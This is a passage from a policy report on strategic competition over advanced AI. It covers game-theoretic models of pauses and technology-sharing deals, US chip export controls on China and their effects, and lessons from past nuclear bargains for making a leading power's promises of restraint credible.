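Stafford and Trager also model a leader that pays the rival to stop research instead of sharing discoveries. Paying seems simpler because money gives the rival no knowledge it could later use in a race. In this version, the gap between leader and rival grows whenever the leader makes a discovery, and the rival's threat to resume racing gets weaker.

Suppose the rival would stop racing without payment at a gap of 5, so the leader could stop paying there. At a gap of 4, the rival knows that one more discovery by the leader will end the payments, so it may prefer to race while it still has some chance. The leader foresees this and sees no point in paying at a gap of 4 either. The same reasoning applies at 3 and at each smaller gap back to the start, so the two states never make the deal. This is the commitment problem again, because the leader's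 promise to keep paying becomes less credible as the leader pulls ahead. A large payment at the start would not solve it, since the rival could take the money and continue its research.

Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the gap constant. The rival can always return to the race from the same distance, so the leader always has as much reason to keep the deal as it had at the start. Technology has this advantage over cash when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. When discoveries are rare, cash payments would last so long that the rival might accept them anyway. In some other cases in the paper's model, cash works and technology sharing does not.

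This is a problem for offering a rival AI services over the internet. The leader can cut these services off at any time, and a rival that only uses them learns little of what it would need to build its own systems. Its ability to race would shrink over time, much as it would if the leader paid in cash, and the leader would have less reason to continue the service. So the offer that best protects the leader against a secret programme gives the rival the least protection against being cut off.

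In one extension of the model, the trailing state can do research in secret while still receiving technology from the leader. It cannot openly use what it finds, and an accident would reveal the research. Under some parameter values, the trailing state would gain by cheating, so the leader refuses the deal from the start. Under others, it prefers to rely on the free technology, for example when transformative AI is many periods away or accidents are very harmful. The deal can then hold even though the leader cannot inspect.

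In another extension, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the rival asks for one item of technology on a fixed schedule, whatever the leader claims to have found. This arrangement can also stop the race, but bad luck can end it. With ν at 0.4, a leader makes no discovery in three periods about 22% of the time. If this happened often enough, the gap would close and the leader would have nothing left to deliver. Because the rival could not tell this from cheating, the race would resume.

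These results show that a deal could hold despite poor monitoring, but each extension of the model assumes that only one state can hide its actions. A real agreement would have to hold when both states could hide their actions, and most governments would be reluctant to rely on a rival's cost-benefit calculations without inspections.

### How the winner's advantage changes the result

In most other models, a larger prize for the winner makes cooperation harder. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, reduce the choice to one inequality. Two equal countries either develop AGI at a normal pace or speed up and take fewer precautions. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If one country speeds up alone, the cautious one has a chance x, below 0.5, of getting there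 first. Any speeding up costs both countries c. Both then race if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

For instance, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, speeding up alone is worth an extra 2. If the shared cost is below 2, each country will therefore race whatever the other does. Above 2, mutual caution becomes stable, but mutual racing remains stable too, because a country that expects its rival to speed up still does better by doing the same.

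Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Caution is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if cautious development is more rewarding in the meantime. Their result suggests starting talks early, because the final prize matters more to each decision as AGI gets closer.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one state to be ahead, and they let the harm from losing control of superintelligence exceed the value of winning. They set a safe win at 1 and express the cost of lost control, C, as a multiple of it. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the loser gets nothing. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins. Let q be the other state's chance of winning if both pause. With the values in the paper's main illustration,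 a state will join a rival's pause if

C ≥ 5.18Wq − 1

It will pause even while the rival races if C ≥ 19.7Wq − 1.

If two states are equal and W is 1, both race when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. Reducing W to 0.7 lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. A leading power could therefore make a pause easier to reach by convincing its rival that losing would not mean subordination.

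If one state is far enough ahead that it would win 88% of the time after a joint pause, the formula implies that it pauses on its own once C passes about 1.4, but the trailing state does not join it until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the trailing state uses the leader's caution to try to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion.

The opposite happens in Stafford and Trager's model, where a rival that is further behind is more willing to stop. The difference comes from what the rival receives. Under the moratorium it gets only lower risk, and a rival with a small chance of winning finds a gamble attractive. Under the sharing deal it receives technology for as long as it holds back. A leading power that wanted a distant rival to accept a pause would therefore probably have to offer some other benefit as well.

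The pause in Roussel and colleagues' model is also less strict than the word "moratorium" suggests. When both states pause, one of them still wins, usually the leader, so the trailing state is agreeing to a slow, safe race that it expects to lose. It might prefer a true halt that froze the competition at the present gap.

The effect of a larger prize also depends on who receives it. Stafford and Trager's deal reserves transformative AI for the leader, so a larger prize gives a leader that fears losing more reason to keep the deal. In the RAND and moratorium models, cooperation leaves the prize open to both sides, so a larger prize gives each of them more reason to grab it.

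*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the winner of the race would dominate the loser in every domain. Unlike a nuclear power in the Cold War, a state that waited could not retaliate, and its waiting would not reduce the risk of catastrophe. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from a similar assumption but reach the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence could cancel out a nuclear arsenal, rivals would have reason to attack a project to build it before it succeeded, and a system that powerful would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. States that understood this would prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expected others to.

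The disagreement is mostly about whether one state's restraint can affect the other's. Waiting achieves nothing if the rival will go ahead regardless, but it can achieve a great deal if the rival would also wait once it could verify that the first state was holding back. Katzke and Futerman think such verification is possible because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That is optimistic, since both use the same chips and data centres.

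The newer RAND work, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), adds the option of interference. It finds that the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but that in a single encounter the stable outcome is for each to sabotage the other. The prospect of a "wonder weapon", repeated encounters and the possibility of a first strike all make matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. Root found that repeated encounters hurt cooperation, whereas Abraham and colleagues found that they could help. Repetition therefore does not favour cooperation by itself, and what each side can do to the other between rounds also matters.

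*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no final prize. The competitors are two firms, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does, and both face a risk of disaster when the most advanced system gets ahead of safety research. The firms race if this risk is low, but if it is high, the leader stops at a chosen point and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up, without any deal or transfer. This restraint is plausible for a leader that expects to keep competing, but less so for one that expects a single breakthrough to decide the race.

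### What the models leave out

Stafford and Trager assume that a state's research succeeds at a constant rate. But computing capacity keeps growing during a pause, so a state that breaks an agreement in its third year could advance much faster than one that breaks it in the first month. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates the effect on a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. If the follower breaks the agreement at the start, it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Most of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has fewer of these left to absorb as it catches up. If it breaks the agreement after two years, it needs only 5.7 months.

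The leader therefore has less and less time to respond to cheating, and must spend more on monitoring to deter it. In Gan's illustration, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement. These figures depend on invented values for each country's gains, so they are not forecasts. The growing need for monitoring is a more reliable result, and it suggests that a long agreement would need to limit the growth of computing capacity as well as its use.

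Sharing knowledge is also harder than the model's units imply. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) objects that knowledge consists of evidence together with a framework for interpreting it, so one developer cannot simply hand it to another like a commodity. Two governments could disagree about whether a transferred method was worth as much as the leader's newest discovery. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could instead release everything it knew up to a certain date. This would be easier to check, but the rival would still have to trust that the release was complete.

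All these models treat each side as one rational decision-maker, and nearly all include only two sides. In practice, elections could replace the leader who made the deal, companies might resist giving away their discoveries, and third countries could sell the rival chips or start their own programmes. The models also leave out states' concern about rank. A permanent gap of two discoveries would resemble the 60% ratio that Japan accepted in 1922, and politicians in the trailing state could attack it in the same way, even if the deal made their country richer.

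The model's most important omission for a settlement after an AI lead is what the winner does next. Stafford and Trager's game ends when one state reaches transformative AI, and the loser then suffers a harm of κ forever. In reality, the winner would decide how harshly to treat the loser, and how a state expected to be treated if it lost would affect whether it kept the deal. Suppose the leader could convincingly promise terms that reduced the trailing state's κ from 4 to 1, while its own κ stayed at 4. Under the same equations, a deal would then be possible at a gap of 1 as well as 2, because the close rival would no longer need to gamble on winning. The promise would not help at a gap of 3, where the leader is the one that prefers to stop sharing.

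## Withholding technology: chip controls and China's drive for self-sufficiency

A deal like Stafford and Trager's keeps the gap between the leading power and its rival constant, but the United States has mostly tried to widen its lead over China in AI. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train and run AI models, and of the machines used to make those chips. This is technology denial, which means withholding equipment or knowledge to keep a rival behind.

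In the simplified model, denial lowers the rival's chance of a successful challenge (p). But it also takes away trade that contributes to the rival's share (s) and to what it would lose by mounting a challenge (c). Suppose a rival that can buy chips freely has a share of 0.2, a 0.3 chance of success and a cost of 0.1. A challenge is worth 0.3 minus 0.1, or 0.2, which equals its share, so the settlement just holds. An embargo cuts the chance to 0.15, the share to 0.15 and the cost to 0.05. A challenge is then worth 0.1, less than the share, and the settlement is safer. If the rival's own chip industry later brings its chance back to 0.3, a challenge is worth 0.25, more than its share of 0.15, and the leading power has no supplies left to cut off.

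Withholding technology therefore delays a rival, and the value of doing so depends on how long the rival needs to build substitutes and whether it would have built them anyway.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

Washington first restricted individual companies. In 2019 and 2020 it cut off Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, from American technology and from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips. It also restricted sales to SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extended the controls to the whole country.

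| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licences to sell China the best AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Extends the limits to slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world |
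| April–May 2025 | Requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, another chip made for China, but drops plans to enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July–August 2025 | Lets H20 sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allows sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with 25% going to the US government |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for large-scale remote access by Chinese companies and formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule |

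The 2022 rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, reduced the data rate to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. BIS took a year to extend the rule to these versions, which gave Chinese buyers time to stock up.

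The controls on chipmaking machines have been steadier. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. The Netherlands and Japan also restricted some older machines in 2023, so the main producing countries were acting together, as the nuclear suppliers had after 1975.

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February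 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by a chip research firm. BIS also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass chips on to China.

BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing limits. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". But the government had spent much of that year offering to license the H200.

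In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to build AI supply chains, from minerals to finished chips, among friendly countries. It had 24 members by June 2026, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026). In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The US has attached some benefits to the coalition, including $50 million for a cargo-tracking platform in Panama. A further $250 million fund is only a proposal. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) points to doubts about how the members will finance and monitor their commitments. Pax Silica could eventually coordinate export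 controls, but so far it has mainly organised discussions and a few projects.

### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI studied Huawei's data centres at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). It estimated the buildings' power from the cooling units visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. It estimates that Horinger runs about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together have the computing power of 81,000 H100s. This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

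The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, so the share could be as low as 3% or as high as 12%. Horinger is still probably one of China's largest sites, since Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

Estimates of the national gap are smaller. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. Both figures are uncertain, partly because Washington cannot know how China uses computing power without better information about the customers, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues.

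The gap in chip production is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and Nvidia's to 23 million, a ratio of about 26 to one. The gap in total computing capacity is smaller because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they bought legally, rented abroad or obtained from smugglers.

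Two shortages hold Huawei back:

- **Memory.** High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit for now. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and half use a slower Chinese type. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.
- **Manufacturing.** Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC must print fine circuits in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's advantage of about two to one to last through 2030.

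Even Horinger does not run entirely on Chinese-made hardware. The 910C chip makes up nearly all of the site's capacity, and a teardown found that it contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

Smuggling has probably added as much to China's computing power as a year of Huawei's production. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis's data show that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, that is equivalent to over a million H100s. SemiAnalysis has also counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, so closing the rental route is already depriving Chinese companies of capacity and American suppliers of sales.

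TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model to the public on Huawei's Ascend chips. The official newspaper Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) ("DeepSeek open-sources again, domestic computing speeds up again") reports that in live use, requests averaged 98,400 tokens (pieces of text) and the median wait for the first token of the answer was 277 milliseconds. But the system had already processed and stored 97.2% of the input during earlier requests, so an average request contained only about 2,800 new tokens.

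The release shows that Chinese chips can serve a popular model at scale. Training is harder, and Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer training on Western chips for at least the next few years because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. In a sign of progress, the Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the state-backed CCID institute, told Science and Technology Daily that running models on Ascend chips could also free better chips for work on the next generation of models.

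### What Beijing had already planned

China's push for its own chips began well before 2022. In 2014 the government published a plan for the industry and set up an investment fund that raised about 139 billion yuan. In 2015 its Made in China 2025 programme set a target of producing 70% of core components and materials domestically within ten years. CXMT, the memory maker that Huawei now relies on, dates from 2016, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. In July 2022, three months before the national controls, the research firm TechInsights reported that SMIC was already making seven-nanometre chips, two generations ahead of what most observers expected.

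Earlier American restrictions had some influence on China's drive for self-sufficiency. In 2018 a ban on sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, nearly put it out of business, and measures against Huawei followed a year later. But Beijing had adopted its main targets before either. China also became the leading producer of solar panels and electric cars without first being denied foreign supplies of them, so it might well have subsidised AI chips even without the controls.

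The controls had a clearer effect on demand. Chinese AI companies used to buy Nvidia's chips because they were better and their engineers knew Nvidia's software. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes how developers tuned most large models for that software, while those using Huawei's chips had to spend a long time adapting their models. Once the best Nvidia chips became hard to get, companies such as DeepSeek had a reason to do this work, and each improvement they published made it easier for the next company to switch.

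Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that his company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Huang had a commercial interest in making this claim, and the figure leaves out smuggled chips, but the loss of legal sales was real. Beijing caused part of that loss. After Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip in 2025, Chinese regulators questioned the company about possible security flaws and discouraged companies from buying the chip.

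China probably already had the goal of self-sufficiency before the controls. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win, but also made self-sufficiency harder to reach by withholding the machines and memory the chipmakers needed most.

### China's space programme after its exclusion

Supporters of cooperation often cite space as a case where denial backfired. In September 1992 China approved a programme to launch astronauts, then small space laboratories and finally a permanent station. It bought technology and training from Russia in the 1990s, and its first astronaut reached orbit in October 2003.

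The United States restricted contact with China's space program in two steps. In the late 1990s a congressional investigation found that American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets while studying failed launches. Congress then moved commercial satellites onto the list of controlled weapons, which in practice barred satellites with American parts from Chinese rockets. A European manufacturer responded by building satellites without those parts, and China launched several of them. In 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which stops NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without special approval. China never became a partner in the International Space Station.

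China launched its first space laboratory that September and the core of its own station, Tiangong, in April 2021. Tiangong has had a crew continuously since June 2022. Chinese probes made the first landing on the far side of the Moon in January 2019 and brought back the first samples from there in June 2024. China and Russia are planning a lunar research station with other countries, in competition with the American-led Artemis programme.

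The exclusion failed to stop China and lost the United States some influence. When China offered foreign scientists samples from an earlier Moon mission, NASA had to clear it with Congress before researchers it funded could apply. If China had joined the International Space Station, it might have had less reason to pay for its own station, and Washington could have threatened to end the partnership.

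But China had approved its space station 19 years before the Wolf Amendment, so the exclusion did not create the programme. Partnership might also have sped it up by giving China access to American methods.

Space is an imperfect guide to AI chips because a government can build a space station with a few dozen expensive rockets, whether or not they make commercial sense. To compete in AI, China needs millions of good chips every year, most of them cheap enough for companies to use. Withholding technology can do more damage to an industry that depends on mass production. In both cases, though, withholding it encouraged China to build a separate system, with its own partners and standards, which the United States could no longer influence by threatening to cut off supplies.

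### Whether denial preserves leverage or destroys it

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power is China's main shortage and that selling it chips would relieve that shortage. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Measured by processing speed, which is about the same for an H200 as for an H100, those sales would equal more than three years of Huawei's current output. In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supported the claim of a shortage when he said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

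The United States can then use its lead in bargaining. Parrack argues that an advantage in compute becomes more valuable as AI improves, because the same chips can run more artificial researchers and workers, so the United States could slow its most advanced research without losing its lead. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) adds that if Washington does slow down, it should make a serious effort to secure matching restraint from China.

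Opponents reply that China's dependence on American chips gave the United States leverage, because a China that ran its AI on Nvidia's chips would have to consider losing them before it broke an agreement. A complete break could also leave China with less to lose from a war over Taiwan, since it would no longer receive TSMC's best chips, whose production the fighting could stop. This argument is weaker while Huawei cannot make up for the lost chips. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off foreign sales because it cannot yet make enough chips for Chinese customers.

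Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the two policies. In one scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent computing power from large American cloud providers. In the other, it enforces strict limits on remote access, smuggling and H200 sales. American computing capacity would be about seven times China's in 2027 under the looser policy and 12 times under the stricter one. By 2030 the ratio depends heavily on Chinese production:

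| Ratio of US to Chinese computing capacity, 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser policy | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter policy | 17 | 5 |

Whether Chinese production grows slowly or quickly, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. But opponents mainly argue that controls make Chinese production grow faster. If they are completely right, the choice is between a looser policy with slow growth and a stricter one with fast growth, and both end at a ratio of five to one. Strict controls would still give the United States a larger lead for a few years, while the looser policy would leave it with more revenue and a more dependent rival. If Beijing would expand production just as fast either way, as its plans from before 2022 suggest, strict controls look better. They are most valuable if advanced AI arrives before about 2030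 and the United States uses the time to negotiate.

How Beijing interprets the controls affects what it would accept in such a negotiation. In March 2023 President Xi Jinping said that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. A year later he told the Dutch prime minister that no force could stop China's technological progress. Wei Shaojun, a chip specialist at Tsinghua University and an industry official, argued in 2025 that Asian countries should stop building their AI around American chips because the dependence was dangerous. Zhong argues more practically in Science and Technology Daily that Chinese chips can compete for major work before they match the best foreign ones. Leaders have reasons to say such things at home whatever they believe, but Beijing's resistance to the H20 suggests that it acts on them.

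China has also shown that it can retaliate by restricting its own exports. In October 2025, after BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist, Beijing announced much stricter controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronics. Within weeks the two governments suspended both measures for a year. This showed that governments can bargain with export controls, but the United States regained only supplies it had been receiving before. When it allowed H20 and H200 sales, it asked for a share of the revenue but didn't ask for any limit on Chinese AI.

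To trade chips for Chinese restraint, Washington would have to convince Beijing that the supply would continue. In 2025 Washington blocked the H20 in April and allowed it again in July, and a Chinese company that planned around either decision would have been wrong within months. Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely keep wavering while Beijing keeps working towards self-sufficiency. That combination would give up part of the American lead without making China more willing to depend on American chips.

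## How a leading power could make its promises believable

A government deciding whether to trust a leading AI power would look at how earlier promises turned out. Since 1994, Ukraine, North Korea, Libya and Iran have each given up nuclear weapons or limited a nuclear programme in return for promises from stronger states. Foreign forces later attacked Ukraine, Libya and Iran. North Korea secretly broke its agreement, built a bomb and has not been attacked.

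### Four nuclear bargains

In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. American aircraft flew out the centrifuge parts. President George W. Bush said that Libya could regain "a secure and respected place among the nations". The United States lifted most sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, but never promised not to use force.

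When Gaddafi tried to crush an uprising in 2011, the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO aircraft attacked his troops until rebels captured and killed him that October. No Western government had broken a written promise, and Libya had hidden some of its chemical weapons. Even so, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had used the deal to disarm Libya before attacking it, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for handing over his equipment. Libya had been far from building a bomb, so keeping the programme might not have saved Gaddafi, but by 2011 he had nothing left to bargain with.

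In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised Ukraine in writing that they would respect its independence and borders, not use or threaten force against it, and consult in a crisis. In return, Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can’t Make Same Mistake with Putin* (Averre, 2026) describes a dispute over the use of "assurances" in the English text and "guarantees" in the Russian and Ukrainian versions. Steven Pifer, one of the American negotiators, had instructions to put on record that the English meaning applied, so that nobody could read the text as a military commitment. When the Ukrainians asked what Washington would do if Russia broke its word, the Americans said they would not send troops but would "do things", without specifying what.

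Russia broke the agreement by seizing Crimea in 2014, and its foreign minister stayed away from the consultations that followed. Pifer doubts that Ukraine could have kept the weapons, because most of the infrastructure for maintaining them was in Russia. Leonid Kuchma, who signed for Ukraine, told Averre that he had trusted Boris Yeltsin and could not have foreseen how Russia would change under Vladimir Putin. Kuchma now wants any new agreement to state who will do what in each situation. President Volodymyr Zelensky drew a similar lesson in November 2026, asking for legal guarantees that would last for decades and not depend on one American president, according to the Ukrainian news site DSnews.ua. Bill Clinton, who signed for the United States, wrote that December that Ukraine had every right to expect the other signatories to keep their commitments (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine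 kept its word* (2026)). Belarus and Kazakhstan received similar assurances in 1994, and no signatory has attacked either.

The United States and North Korea both fell short of the bargain they made in the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea promised to freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium reactors, under inspection. The United States promised to arrange two power reactors by a target date of 2003 and to supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first was ready. It also promised to move towards normal relations and give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The oil often came late, and builders did not pour the first reactor's foundations until August 2002. By then North Korea had secretly begun a uranium enrichment programme. The United States confronted it in October 2002 and stopped the oil. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left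 the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested a nuclear bomb.

The freeze had stopped plutonium production for eight years, a considerable achievement for a deal that both sides neglected. American officials concluded that North Korea would cheat on any agreement that left its facilities standing. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, North Korea's foreign ministry said that accepting disarmament through inspections invited war, and that only a strong military deterrent could prevent one.

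Iran's 2015 agreement was the most detailed of the four. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years, and to accept close inspection. The United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted their nuclear-related sanctions. In May 2018 President Trump left the agreement and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. He objected that its main limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles. A month later, when Trump met the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, an Iranian government spokesman warned Kim that Trump might cancel their agreement before getting home.

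Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and was enriching to 60% by 2021. In June 2025, during new talks, Israel attacked Iran and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again in February 2026, as Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran’s nuclear program* (2026) recounts.

The interim accord of June 2026 committed Iran, at a minimum, to diluting its enriched uranium under international supervision, and allowed 60 days to negotiate a permanent agreement, according to Today.az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026). The United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them (AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026)). The two sides soon disagreed about the order of the steps. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency expected his inspectors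 to visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said they could come only after a final deal (AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026)).

No final deal had followed by November. Mediators were circulating a draft at the start of the month (Reuters' *Iranians have left Doha talks, draft proposal for US deal being circulated* (2026)). On 10 November, Qatar reported progress but would not predict a date for a deal, and the Strait of Hormuz was still closed (Xinhua's *Qatar reports progress in U.S.-Iran negotiations* (2026)). Iran said it would discuss its own nuclear proposal only after Washington had met seven demands (The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future*).

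Trump now wants an agreement that no later president can reverse, according to Daily Pakistan's *Trump seeks 'Forever Nuclear Deal' with Iran* (2026). Iran asked the Biden administration for the same thing in 2021 and 2022, and American negotiators replied that no president could legally bind the next. Even a treaty ratified by the Senate would not fully solve this problem, because the United States has withdrawn from two major arms control treaties since 2002.

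### Two obstacles to a credible promise

A leading AI power would face a harder version of the same problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive AI advantage to threaten their survival. The aim is to avert a preventive war. The restraint Patell and Guest describe leaves the United States free to build the most powerful AI, compete economically and defend its allies. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by contrast, restraint means having fewer military commitments abroad.

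Two obstacles stand in the way:

- **Power shift.** A penalty that would deter the United States today may mean little to it once it has a decisive advantage. If AI makes the country many times richer, a fine of a trillion dollars could become affordable. If other states can no longer hurt it, their anger matters less too.
- **Type shift.** "Type" is the game theorists' word for what a government privately wants. A president who sincerely means to respect other countries may lose the next election, or may think differently once domination becomes easy.

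The first obstacle is a severe form of the commitment problem. The second explains much of what went wrong for Ukraine after Yeltsin left office and for Iran after Barack Obama did. A rival could trust an American president and still have good reason to worry about that president's successors.

### Why an aggressive state would imitate most signals

Promises are easy to make, so governments try to show their intentions by accepting costs. Patell and Guest use a standard division of these signals into four kinds, which differ in when the state bears the cost and whether keeping its promise spares it that cost.

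| Signal | Cost if the leader keeps its promise | Cost if it breaks its promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | None | A penalty, such as a ruined reputation | A public pledge |
| Sunk cost | Paid at once | The same | Mobilising troops in a crisis |
| Instalment cost | Paid over time | The same | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Paid at once, then recovered | Paid at once and lost | Assets held by a third country |

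States have traditionally shown that they are willing to fight by mobilising troops and maintaining foreign bases. Showing that they will hold back is harder, because an aggressive state has more reason than a peaceful one to reassure its rival while it waits for an advantage.

The paper's appendices prove this with a simple game. The leader is either restrained, and gains nothing from using a decisive advantage against its rival, or aggressive, and gains V_D from doing so. It chooses a signal of size m. The rival sees the signal but not the leader's intentions, and decides whether to start a preventive war in which each side would lose c. If there is no war, the leader obtains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. If it does, the rival loses V_B, which is more than c.

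Suppose that V_D is 50, V_B is 20 and c is 5, and that the rival will attack unless it sees a signal. If the signal is a sunk cost, a restrained leader will spend at most 5 on it, because it would lose 5 in the war that the signal prevents. An aggressive leader will spend up to 55, since peace saves it the same 5 and lets it take the 50 later. An aggressive leader can therefore match anything a restrained one would spend, so the rival learns nothing from the signal. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

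A public pledge works differently because only a leader that breaks it pays. If breaking it costs 10, an aggressive leader will make the pledge, break it and come out 40 ahead. If breaking it costs 50 or more, trampling the rival no longer pays, and both kinds of leader will keep their word. The rival still can't tell them apart, but it doesn't need to. The pledge is credible if

V_D ≤ m

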